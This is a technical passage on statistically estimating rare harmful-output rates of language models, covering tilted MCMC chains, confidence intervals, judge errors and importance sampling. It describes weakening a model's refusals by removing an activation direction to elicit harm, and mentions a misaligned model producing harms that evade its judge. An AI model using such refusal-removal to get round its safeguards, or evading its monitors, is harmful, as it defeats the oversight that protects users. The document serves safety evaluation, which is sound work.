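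Graded scores and suffix moves don't improve on this. In such a chain q can be larger than h, because a tour may begin harmless and become harmful later, but q can't be smaller. With c = 1 and a separate coin flip for full restarts, the chance of a regeneration at text x is proportional to exp(−βφ(x)), while the chain visits x in proportion to p(x) exp(βφ(x)). The exponentials cancel, so the last text of a tour has distribution p and is harmful with probability h. A tour whose last text is harmful contains harm, so h ≤ q, and n harmless tours again bound h by 3/n. Each tour ends with a full restart, which generates a whole completion, so a direct sampler could have drawn at least n completions for the same number of tokens.

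### A yes-or-no score gains nothing

A longer run of ten million completions finds about 100 harmful ones, so direct sampling estimates h with a relative standard error of 10%.

For the chain, start with the harmful share θ of the target. Łatuszyński and colleagues use the same half-and-half chain with two states to show that their variance bound is sharp. If each state switches to the other with probability b/2, then

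σ² = ¼ × (2 − b)/b.

Here b = 0.00002, so σ² is 25,000 and the standard error of θ after ten million steps is √(25,000/10,000,000) = 0.05. Undoing the tilt gives h = θ/(1 − θ)/100,000, up to a negligible correction. Near θ = 0.5, the relative error in h is four times the absolute error in θ, so h has a relative standard error of 20%. This is twice that of direct sampling, so the chain would need four times as many steps to be as precise.

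The chain spends about five million of its steps at harmless texts, and each of those steps is a fresh draw with a 0.00001 probability of producing a harmful text. This gives about 50 harmful tours. Random variation in that count contributes a relative error of 14%. The lengths of the harmful tours also vary, with a standard deviation about equal to their mean, which contributes another 14%. Added in quadrature, the two give a relative error of 20%.

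Half of this error is avoidable. The user knows that harmful tours last exp(β) steps on average, so their observed lengths add no information about h. Dividing the number of harmful tours by the total number of tours estimates h with a relative standard error of 14%. But that is direct sampling with five million draws, and the other five million steps are wasted.

Changing the tilt does not rescue the method. For small h and a weight W = exp(β), the relative variance of the reweighted estimate is close to

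(2 − 1/W)(1 + hW)/(nh),

which is smallest when W = 1, that is, without any tilt.

| exp(β) | Harmful share of the target | Harmful tours in ten million steps | Relative standard error of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 9 | 47% |

Suffix moves don't help while the score is yes-or-no. Suppose all texts have the same length. The proposals, before any acceptance test, satisfy detailed balance for p, so moves from harmless to harmful texts are as frequent as moves from harmful to harmless ones. Under p the chain is at a harmful text only a fraction h of the time, so each kind of move makes up at most a fraction h of all moves. The tilted target divides the probability of every harmless text by Z, which is 2 here, so the chain enters the harmful set on at most h/2 of its steps, or 50 in ten million, however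 the cuts are chosen. Detailed balance also makes the variance at least that of a two-state chain that crosses equally often, so the relative standard error is still at least 20%. Suffix moves take less compute than full restarts because they rewrite only about half the text, but direct sampling with half as many completions has an error of only 14%.

### Graded scores and local moves together

Any gain must come from breaking the rare event into less rare steps. Suppose every answer consists of five passages of equal length. Each passage continues towards harm with probability 0.1 if all the earlier ones did, and the answer is harmful if all five do. So h is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, as before. The judge now adds 0.2 to the score for each passage before the first harmless one. With exp(β) = 100,000, each such passage multiplies a text's weight by 10, which offsets its probability of 0.1. The chain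 therefore spends roughly a sixth of its time at each of the six possible scores.

Each move of the chain picks one of the five passages at random, keeps everything before it, and rewrites the rest. If the first three passages already lead toward harm, one move in five starts rewriting at the fourth, and one in ten of those rewrites makes the fourth lead toward harm too. The chain can therefore reach a harmful answer gradually, without relying on a one-in-100,000 event at any step. The exact variance for this chain gives a relative standard error of 1.5% after ten million steps, compared with 10% for ten million direct samples. The chain needs about 210,000 steps to reach 10%.

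The graded score and proposals other than full restarts are both necessary. With the same graded score but only full restarts, each proposal is still harmful with probability 0.00001, and the relative standard error after ten million steps is at least 15%.

The restart bound does not reflect the improvement. Only one of the five cuts is a full restart, so the guaranteed burn-in for a tolerance of 0.01 is about 420,000 steps, even if the user knows that Z is 5.5. The distribution of the score actually comes within 0.01 of its target in about 570 steps. The bound leaves out what makes this chain worth running, so the user has to measure any convergence faster than the bound guarantees.

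The example is also an easy case for the chain, because the score rewards every stage on the way to harm and there is always a cut that repairs exactly the passage that went wrong. There are fewer such stages when a model's first few words determine whether it refuses. Dorman and colleagues note that when a property is zero for nearly all texts, the method requires a substitute score that varies smoothly and correlates well with the property. They suggest deriving one from expert knowledge or reward models. Their own experiments did not need a substitute, since readability and log-probability already vary from text to text.

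### Error bars from a few harmful tours

When a run contains exactly one harmful tour, the regenerative standard error of the estimated rate very nearly equals the estimate itself, however long that tour was. The usual 95% interval then extends from below zero to 2.96 times the estimate. Because the estimate is proportional to the length of the harmful tour, the whole interval is too low if that tour happens to be short.

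With 100,000 tours in the yes-or-no example, the expected number of harmful tours is 1. In 37% of runs there are no harmful tours, and the interval is a single point at zero. In another 11% there is one harmful tour, but that tour is too short for the interval to reach the true rate. A smaller share of runs have two or more harmful tours and still miss the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval covers it only about half the time.

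A similar problem occurs in ordinary language model benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using error bars based on the central limit theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the error bar has zero width. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions.

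Bowyer and colleagues' results for clustered questions are the closest to this case. A reading test may ask several questions about each passage, and a common correction adds up the errors within each passage and then squares the totals. Apart from a factor that is negligible in large samples, this is the regenerative standard error with passages in place of tours. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave poor coverage in small samples. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size tested. That model would need changing for tours, because it treats a cluster's size as unrelated to its outcomes, and harmful tours here are 100,000 times as long as harmless ones.

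For independent samples they recommend either Wilson's interval, which evaluates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the estimate, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* takes a similar view of the textbook interval:

 it is erratic for proportions near 0 or 1, above all in small samples. The proportions in that 2026 paper measure how well a classifier agrees with human labels, so the same caution applies to a judge's error rates.

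The Bayesian interval can exclude the true rate when harms are very rare. The code that Bowyer and colleagues supply cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end. After 10,000 harmless completions, this gives an interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00037. If the true rate is 0.000001, 99% of runs of that length contain no harm, and in those runs the interval lies entirely above the true rate. An interval that starts at zero avoids this problem.

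### Precision relative to the rate

A margin of error of one percentage point is useful when the rate is 40%, but not when it is 0.001%, a thousand times smaller than the margin. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, therefore divide the margin by the rate. They recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50% and consider anything above 100% unacceptable.

McGrath and Burke also show that a sample size chosen for a margin in percentage points can be far too small when events are rare. About 600 samples are enough for a margin of four percentage points, whatever the true rate. But if the true rate is 0.00001, the textbook 95% interval from 600 samples covers it only 0.6% of the time, because nearly every set of 600 contains no events. Estimating that rate to within 20% of its value takes 9.6 million samples, and to within 50% takes 1.5 million. McGrath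 and Burke find that the common intervals perform similarly at relative margins of 50% or less, so the choice between them matters mainly when there are too few data to be informative.

With margins of 1.96 standard errors, direct sampling needs about 15 harmful completions for a relative margin of 50% and 96 for one of 20%. The yes-or-no chain needs 31 and 192 harmful tours, because the tour lengths add variation. It takes 38 million steps to reach the 20% margin.

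Bai and Lam (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* that counting harmful events to check whether there are enough is partly circular. Observing 30 events suggests that the expected number is near 30, but that inference relies on the kind of approximation the user wants to check. Even when the variance is known, the general theorem they cite allows the coverage of a one-sided normal bound to be off by up to 0.47 divided by the square root of the expected number of events. That is about nine percentage points at 30 expected events and five at 100. Real errors are usually smaller, but a user who wants a guarantee needs an exact interval.

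Relative precision is undefined when the estimate is zero. Dorman and colleagues had this problem when they compared their chains with direct sampling in ranges where direct sampling had found nothing. They had to substitute either half the smallest rate that direct sampling had detected or the chains' own estimate. The second choice makes the comparison depend on the chains' estimate being correct.

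### Diagnostics from the tours

The most informative number is how many complete tours contain a harmful output. This count serves the same purpose as the number of harmful completions in direct sampling, so a run of ten million steps is still a small sample if only three of its tours do.

The longest tour's share of the run shows how much the result depends on chance in a single tour. If the share is 50%, half the data come from one tour. In the yes-or-no chain, the longest tour in a run of ten million steps is typically about 450,000 steps, or 4.5% of the run.

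Mykland, Tierney and Yu proposed a plot that shows all the tours at once. At each regeneration, it plots the share of the run's steps completed against the share of its tours completed. The points lie close to the diagonal when regenerations are evenly spread, and a very long tour appears as a vertical jump. In the ten-million-step run, the plot has about 50 jumps, each around 1% of its height.

For the false zero, however, the plot is a perfect diagonal and the longest tour is one step out of 10,000. The run passes both diagnostics because they can only reveal long tours that it has already entered. Two other checks can expose the problem. The first is to calculate how long a tour could last from the sampler's design. If the chain attempts a full restart with probability ρ, it may need as many as exp(β)/ρ steps on average to regenerate from a text with the highest score. In the example this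 is 100,000 steps, ten times the length of the run, so the run's standard error should not be trusted. The second check is to start a separate chain from a known harmful text, written by hand if necessary. After 10,000 steps this chain would still be at a harmful text about 90% of the time, which would contradict the run that found none. Because the second chain does not start from ν, its first tour should be left out of the estimate.

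A run can contain many harmful tours and still miss some kinds of harm. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this failure for importance sampling in safety tests of self-driving cars. In its example, a standard normal variable counts as dangerous if it is either very high or very low, and the sampler draws only from around the high threshold. With thresholds of 4 and −3, the true probability of danger is 0.00138. The sampler would reach the low region about once in a trillion draws, so its estimate settles near 0.00003, less than a fortieth of the true value, yet its standard error looks good. A text sampler could fail in the same way if the score used to steer it were high for harmful answers in English but not in other languages.

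### What to report

A reader can judge a harm rate estimated from a chain only if the report also gives the tour counts. The table shows a minimum set of figures to report for the two runs of the yes-or-no chain, with typical values for the longer run.

| Item | 10,000 steps, no harm found | Ten million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tours | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Tours containing harm | 0 | 50 |
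| Longest tour, as a share of the run | 0.01% | 4.5% |
| Longest average time to regenerate, from the design | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| Harm rate | at most 0.0003 (95% bound) | 0.00001, relative standard error 20% |
| Direct sampling with as many completions | at most 0.0003 (95% bound) | 0.00001, relative standard error 10% |

Researchers should also report whether the run ended in the middle of a tour and, if so, whether that tour contained a harmful output. When no tour contains a harmful output, they should report the upper bound instead of the estimate of zero and its standard error.

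## Which assumptions does a real language-model pipeline break?

A run with many harmful tours can still give the wrong harm rate if the software around the model violates the theorems' assumptions. Some violations can be corrected exactly, but the judge's errors cannot, and running the chain longer does not reduce them.

### Decoding that excludes some texts

A chain converges to its target only if it can reach every text that has positive probability under that target. Many text generators prevent this by excluding improbable tokens at each step, either with the top-p setting described earlier or with top-k decoding, which keeps only the k most probable tokens.

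Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.95 and gives full instructions with probability 0.05, and the two answers begin with different tokens. The deployed service does not truncate, so the harm rate h is 0.05. An evaluator runs an untilted chain with top-p set to 0.9. The refusal holds more than 90% of the probability, so the chain never proposes anything else. If the chain starts at the refusal, it stays there and the estimate is 0. If it starts at the instructions, the exact Metropolis–Hastings rule rejects every refusal because the reverse proposal is impossible, and the estimate is 1. Both estimates have a standard error of zero. Under the shortcut rule, in which the model's probabilities cancel, the chain accepts the first refusal and never returns to the instructions.

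The opposite mismatch occurs if the service truncates and the evaluator does not. The evaluator can then report a rate of 5% for an answer that no user can receive. Over a long text, truncation can exclude most of the original probability. For example, if it excluded 10% of the probability at each of 100 tokens, the remaining texts would hold only 0.003% of the original probability.

Karan and Du's claim that proposals can use any sampling strategy therefore holds for low-temperature sampling, which leaves every token possible, but not for top-k or top-p sampling. Angell and colleagues need a similar condition for importance sampling, and meet it by mixing the target model's next-token probabilities into the proposal at every step.

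For a harm rate, the simplest fix is to run the chain with the deployed service's decoding settings and define p as the distribution those settings produce. All the earlier formulas then hold, including the cancellation. To use truncated proposals with an untruncated target p, an evaluator can add occasional full restarts from p, but the truncated moves must then use the exact acceptance rule, which requires token probabilities.

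### Settings that change during the run

The regenerative standard error assumes that all tours are drawn from one distribution, so the chain must use the same transition rule throughout. Annealing and block-by-block generation break this assumption because each stage has its own target distribution. Dorman and colleagues also suggest moving to the next tilt, or stopping, once the Gelman–Rubin statistic falls below a threshold, which would make the schedule depend on the output.

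Tuning the sampler in response to the current text can bias even the average. Suppose the target distribution gives harmful texts a total probability of 50%, and the sampler has two settings. The chain switches between harmless and harmful texts with probability 0.5 per step under the first setting and 0.1 under the second. Either setting alone gives a harmful share of 50%. But if a tuning rule picks the first setting at harmless texts and the second at harmful ones, the chain enters the harmful set with probability 0.5 and leaves it with probability 0.1, so it spends 83% of its time there in the long run.

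One fix is to tune the sampler in a pilot run, discard that run, and freeze the settings. In 1998, Gilks, Roberts and Sahu proposed another, which is to keep tuning but change the settings only at regenerations. Each tour then depends on earlier ones only through the settings the user chose.

This works especially well for chains with full restarts. With c = 1 and a restart probability of ρ, every tour starts from the model distribution p, whatever the tilt. The reweighted tour sums A_r and B_r also have the same averages at every tilt. The average of B_r is the average tour length, Z/ρ, times the average of 1/w under π, which is 1/Z, so it equals 1/ρ. The average of A_r is h/ρ. The difference A_r − hB_r therefore has mean zero even if the user chose the tilt after seeing all the earlier tours, and tours with different tilts can go into one estimate of h. However, the user cannot change anything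 during a tour, and a harmful tour may last 100,000 steps.

### Acceptance ratios with rounding errors

The Metropolis–Hastings rule assumes exact probabilities, but a language model's computed probabilities vary slightly from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the order of additions can depend on what else is in the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a primary reason most language-model services appear nondeterministic.

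In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the variation by running four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on the same questions, in batches with other questions, on four types of processor. For about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01 percentage points, but for about 1% the gap reached 5 percentage points. Larger batches gave more variation, while processor type and model size made little difference.

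Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect is significant for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 and 1. This holds for absolute differences in probability, but an acceptance ratio depends on relative differences. With two possible tokens, a small change δ in the score of a token with probability p changes its probability by about p(1 − p)δ and the logarithm of its probability by about (1 − p)δ. The relative error is therefore largest for improbable tokens. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in the scores at all probability levels, so texts made of unlikely tokens should have the least reliable ratios.

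The errors also add up over the tokens of a text. Suppose two texts each contain 100 tokens whose probabilities have independent errors of 1%. Each text's probability is then typically off by 10%, and their ratio by 14%. If the target is the power distribution with α = 4 and the proposals come from p, the acceptance rule uses the cube of this ratio, which is typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

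The effect of these errors depends on how fast the chain converges. Suppose fresh errors at each step change the acceptance probability by at most ε on average, and the exact chain satisfies P(x, ·) ≥ s₀ν(·) for all x. Each step multiplies the existing total variation distance between the distributions of the exact and perturbed chains by at most 1 − s₀, and adds at most ε. The long-run distribution is therefore within ε/s₀ of the target. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.025 when s₀ = 0.4, but 1,000 when s₀ = 0.00001, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

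Specially written numerical routines can make the outputs bit-for-bit identical, though *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that this has a downside. Suffix resampling with a tilted target is easier, because the model's probabilities cancel, so the acceptance rule does not need them. If each token gets new, independent rounding errors, the cancellation is exact for the distribution averaged over those errors, which is also the one that users of the service face.

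Other samplers need probabilities that many interfaces do not return. *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) runs Metropolis–Hastings over the prompts of question-answering systems, including closed models. It uses open models to estimate the closed models' probabilities, and shortens the calculation by using small batches of data. Its prompts raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems to 15.0%, from 9.0% with a fixed prompt. An approximate target is good enough when success is measured by correct answers, but a harm rate estimated this way would partly describe the open model instead of the closed one.

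### A judge that changes its mind

A language model used as a judge may give the same text different scores. If the sampler rescores the current text at every step, this variation changes the chain's target distribution.

Suppose the model writes text A and text B equally often. The judge always scores A at 0.5, but scores B at 0 or 1 with equal probability. With β = log 4, the weights are 2 for A and either 1 or 4 for B. A chain that makes full restarts and draws new scores at every step accepts moves in either direction between A and B with an average probability of 0.75, so it spends half its time at each text. The average of 1/w is 0.5 at A and 0.625 at B, so reweighting gives B a probability of 55.6% instead of 50%.

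Storing each score with its text corrects for randomness in the judge's scores. The state becomes a pair (x, φ), where x is a text drawn from the model and φ is its score, which the judge draws once, when the sampler proposes x. The target distribution over pairs is proportional to the probability of drawing x and φ together, times exp(βφ), so weighting each pair by exp(−βφ) recovers the model distribution exactly. The algorithm in Dorman and colleagues already stores the score, though their scores are not random. Storing the score does not correct for a judge that is consistently wrong.

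### False alarms outnumber rare harms

Suppose the true harm rate h is 0.00001, and the judge flags every harmful completion but also one in 1,000 harmless ones. It then flags a fraction of about 0.00101 of all completions, and false alarms outnumber true harms 100 to 1. Ten million completions give a narrow 95% interval, from about 0.00099 to 0.00103, but these values are about 100 times h.

Even a much better judge, with a false-positive rate of 0.0001, would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless completions 63% of the time. Such errors could explain most of the 74.0% of queries for which Angell and colleagues counted at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, so if the judge's false-positive rate was the same for every query, it was at most about 0.00002 for that model's answers. The judge may be less accurate for other models.

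A tilted chain visits the judge's false positives more often, along with the real harms. With a yes-or-no score and exp(β) = 100,000, the chain spends about 99% of its time at flagged texts, but still only 1% of those are harmful. A score can also be high for texts it was not meant to catch, such as the long repetitions that counted as hard to read in Dorman and colleagues' experiment.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how large such errors can be when people are trying to make a model misbehave. People checked 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged and found many of them harmless. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success made up to 10,000 attempts per query but had the lowest success after a correction for false alarms.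 A search for rare harms also draws many samples, so it collects false alarms in the same way. Adding more judges does not reliably fix this, since on some queries nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the flagged rate with a formula from medical testing:

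corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

where sensitivity is the share of true harms that the judge flags. People label a calibration set to estimate both error rates, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in them. In tests on human preferences between chatbots' answers, the 95% intervals covered the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

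The rates in those tests were far from zero. In the example, the formula subtracts 0.001 from 0.00101, so a relative error of 0.1% in the false-positive rate changes the answer by 10%. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, reducing the standard error to 10% of h takes about a billion labelled harmless texts. Without the judge, people could reach the same precision by labelling ten million random completions. With perfect sensitivity, the correction saves labels only if the false-positive rate is below the harm rate.

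The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the evaluation. A tilted chain breaks this assumption. In the tilted target above, the false-positive rate among harmless texts is 99% instead of 0.1%. The correction is therefore valid only if the flagged rate is first converted back to the model distribution and the error rates are estimated from ordinary completions.

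A judge's error rates also may not carry over from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. When one judge graded biology answers from two models, J was 0.09 for the first and 0.38 for the second. Using a single calibration set for both models in this case study could make the worse model appear better with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model. But a high J is not enough when harms are rare. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 has a J of 0.899, but nearly all its alarms are false if the harm occurs much less often than once in 1,000 outputs.

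In prediction-powered inference, the user multiplies the judge's average verdict on a large unlabelled sample by a constant λ, then adds the average of (true label − λ × verdict) on a small labelled sample (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, 2026). The resulting estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is. But according to *No Free Lunch* (2025), it need not be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, particularly when the verdicts and the true labels are weakly correlated. With a very large unlabelled sample, the best λ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation, which is about 1% in the example. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of labels, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the judge's verdicts are uninformative.

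It is far more efficient to have people label a random sample of the flagged texts and multiply the flagged rate by the share that are truly harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates this way. The table compares how many labels are needed for a relative standard error of 10% in the example, assuming the judge can screen as many completions as necessary.

| Method | Texts that people label | Labels needed |
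|---|---|---|
| No judge | Random completions | 10 million |
| Correction for the judge's error rates | Harmless completions | 1 billion |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | Random completions | 9.9 million |
| Checking the flags | Flagged completions | 10,000 |

Checking the completions that the judge flags measures only the harms it catches, so the result is a lower limit on h if the judge misses any. People would have to label three million unflagged completions and find no harm to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million unflagged completions are harmful. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harms that evade the judge.

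Human labels also contain errors. Epping and Caplin (2026) study people's tendency to miss a larger share of positive cases when such cases are rare, in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They recommend adjusting the share of positive cases among the practice items on which labellers get feedback, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating those probabilities afterwards. Labellers who see one harmful text in 100,000 are likely to miss a larger share of harmful texts than labellers who see one in 100, which is another reason to check flagged texts.

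### One prompt and one model version

Every theorem so far concerns a single distribution p, so a bound for one prompt does not apply to another, even if the two mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 dangerous queries. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated harm rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful rewording. The second figure is the highest of 25 estimates, so a typical rewording changes the rate less.

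The sampler's settings may not work for other prompts either. Dorman and colleagues used the same tilts for four more prompts. The chains reached rarer texts than direct sampling did in nearly all cases, but not in one tail for one prompt.

To estimate an average harm rate for many prompts, the user must include the variation between prompts in the standard error. Suppose the user draws m prompts at random and n independent completions for each. Let h_i be the harm rate for prompt i, and τ² the variance of h_i across the population of prompts. The variance of the estimated average is

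τ²/m + E[h_i(1 − h_i)]/(mn).

More completions per prompt reduce only the second term. If the user runs one chain per prompt, the regenerative standard errors also cover only the variation within prompts.

For example, suppose 1% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.001 and the rest have a rate of zero. The average is 0.00001 and τ is about 0.0001. With 100 prompts, the first term alone gives a standard error as large as the average, even if the user knows each prompt's rate exactly. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous prompts. With 20,000 prompts and 1,000 completions each, the relative standard error is 10%. Ten million prompts with one completion each give the same precision with half as many completions in total.

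The user can estimate both terms together by treating each prompt's estimated rate as one observation and dividing the standard deviation of these rates by √m. Rewordings of one query should count as a single group. The experiment by Angell and colleagues used 7,725 rewordings of only 309 queries, so an error bar that treated the rewordings as independent would probably be too small.

A new model version has a new p, so it needs a new estimate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes proprietary models partly because their providers often update or retire them without notice. An update during a run also changes the transition rule, and the change may not be detectable from the texts.

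In conversations, the harm rate also depends on how users reply, which is unknown. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user with a second model. A chain could treat a whole conversation as one text and redraw both sides after the cut. The probabilities would still cancel, but the harm rate would apply to conversations with the simulated user.

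## Do other methods give better-supported harm rates?

An evaluator can also estimate a harm rate without running a chain over completions. The alternatives differ in whether they need a burn-in, whether their error bounds hold for a finite sample, what access to the model they require, and how small a rate they can estimate. Direct sampling does well on all of these except estimating small rates. The methods that can estimate much smaller rates either give only a lower bound or assume something about where the harmful texts are. The judge's errors affect the estimates from every method.

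### Direct sampling with an exact interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, turns a count of harmful completions into a range for the harm rate h, with guaranteed coverage at every sample size. Suppose K of n independent completions are harmful. The upper limit is the rate at which a count of K or fewer would have probability α/2, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count of K or more would. The upper limit falls below h only if K is so low that a count of K or fewer has probability below α/2 when the rate is h, and a count that low occurs with probability below α/2. The same is true of the lower limit when K is too high, so with α = 0.05 the interval contains h at least 95% of the time, whatever h is.

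For 100 harmful completions in ten million, the interval runs from 0.0000081 to 0.0000122. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this type of interval to harmful outputs. When no completion is harmful, the paper gives a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is 0.00037 after 10,000 completions. A user who needs only an upper limit can replace α/2 with α, which gives 0.0003, the same as the rule of three.

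The guarantee covers one interval from a sample of fixed size. The limits jump whenever a harmful completion appears, so a user who stops sampling when the limits look favourable loses the guarantee. Choosing among several results also weakens it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combines one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed probability of error among the candidates. Anyone who tests 20 model versions and reports the limit for the safest one needs the same correction.

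The method needs only the model's text, and its one obstacle is the number of completions required. Showing with 95% confidence that h is below one in a million takes about three million completions, all harmless.

### Lower bounds from a tree search

With so few harmful completions, the lower limit is usually zero. Nazeri and colleagues replace it with a bound that holds with certainty. The possible completions form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities along the path. If every continuation of a harmful text is also harmful, a node's whole probability counts towards h once the judge labels its text harmful. A partial search can miss harmful branches but can't count one twice, so the total it finds is at most h.

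The tree is far too large to explore in full, so the search needs guidance. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, average the model's internal activations over each set, and take the difference as a harmful direction. At each step, the search picks the node that best combines high probability with activations in that direction, and extends it by its K most probable next tokens. The bound is still valid if the guidance is poor, but it is smaller.

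For a request to Llama-3.2-3B about making a bomb, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the harm rate at temperature 1. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens gave a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0 to 0.052. Together, these results leave a range of five orders of magnitude for the rate. For a differently worded request to Phi-4, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which proves that a harmful answer is possible but gives almost no information about how often one occurs.

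The condition on continuations holds when the judge is a list of forbidden terms, as in three of the four experiments, because a text that contains such a term still contains it after more text is added. A judge that assesses meaning may change its verdict when later text corrects or retracts an earlier statement, and the total could then exceed h. The search also needs up to K verdicts per node it expands, which takes little compute with a word list but a lot with a language model as judge. The bound applies to the decoding settings used in the search, which kept only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens.

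### Rejection sampling and the shared constant

The burn-in guarantee for a chain with full restarts rests on one fact about the tilted distribution: no text has a weight exp(βφ) above exp(β). Rejection sampling uses the same fact when it keeps a completion x with probability exp(β(φ(x) − 1)). Its draws are exact because the probability of drawing x and keeping it is proportional to π(x):

p(x) exp(β(φ(x) − 1)) = Z exp(−β) π(x),

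where Z exp(−β) is the fraction of completions that the sampler keeps.

For a chain that makes only full restarts, this fraction is also the constant δ in the Doeblin bound. With a tolerance of 0.01, a certified draw from the chain therefore requires 4.6 times as many completions as an exact draw requires on average. The number of harmful texts among m kept draws is binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson interval also applies to the harmful share of π.

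Regenerative MCMC can still add the speed of its suffix moves, but the evidence for that speed has to come from the run itself.

Rejection sampling is still worse than direct sampling for estimating the deployed rate. In the earlier example with a yes-or-no score, h = 0.00001 and exp(β) = 100,000, ten million completions include about 100 harmful ones. The sampler keeps all of these and about 100 of the harmless ones. Estimating h from the kept texts gives a relative standard error of 14%, because both counts vary, while using all ten million completions gives 10%. The sampler has to score that whole direct sample to decide which texts to keep, so discarding most of it only adds noise.

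### Importance sampling with independent draws

An importance sampler makes harm more common by drawing from a different model. If the texts come from a proposal model q, and each has weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), then

ĥ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) 1_H(xᵢ)

is an unbiased estimate of h, provided q can produce every harmful text that p can. The draws are independent and there is no burn-in. The user does need the probability of each text under both models.

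Angell and colleagues build q by weakening the model's tendency to refuse. They find a refusal direction by comparing the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, then remove part of that direction while the model writes. They also mix in the original model's next-token probabilities, and can switch to the original model after a set number of tokens so that only the opening affects the weight. They choose one combination of settings for all queries by searching on a tenth of them. This search relies on harmful texts that trial proposals have already produced.

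They report matching the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example estimating rates around 0.0001 from 500 draws. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, with 20 ordinary questions for each. They mainly measure error as the average log ratio between an estimate and a reference value from 10,000 direct samples.

That reference is imprecise for the rarest harms. One harmful completion in 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.0001, but the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise. They also exclude queries whose reference is zero, which biases the remaining references upward. A query with a true rate of 0.00001 has a 9.5% chance of producing a harmful reference sample, and if it does, the reference is at least ten times too high. The comparison therefore supports the method for rates down to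 about 0.001 but provides little evidence for their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to Phi-4.

### How weights can hide missing harm

A text's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the logarithm of the weight of a 100-token text has a standard deviation of 2. A few texts then dominate the estimate, which is called weight degeneracy, and n draws give about the same precision as n/55 equally weighted draws. Users commonly check for weight degeneracy with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is n when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when a single weight dominates.

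The check covers only the weights in the sample. Suppose a model's harmful answers are either lists, with probability 0.000001, or stories, with probability 0.000009, so that h is 0.00001. The proposal produces harmful lists half the time and harmful stories once in 100,000 draws. About 99% of samples of 1,000 texts contain no harmful stories. All the harmful texts in such a sample have the same weight, so their effective sample size is as high as possible. The estimate is about 0.000001, ten times too low, with a reported relative standard error of 3%. In the other 1% of samples, one story with a weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 0.0009, which is 90 times too high. The estimator is unbiased only because these errors average out over many runs, and its true relative standard error is 900%.

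A chain that never leaves the lists would also give a wrong estimate that looks precise. A chain may miss a region because it doesn't run long enough to reach it, while independent draws miss it because q gives it too little probability.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into the same two parts. If r is the probability of harm under q, the relative variance of one draw is

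(1 − r)/r + χ²/r,

where χ² measures how much the mix of harmful texts under q differs from the mix under p. In the example the first term is 1 and the second is about 81,000. Yang and colleagues warn that χ² is hardest to estimate exactly when it is large, because the texts responsible for it are the ones q rarely writes.

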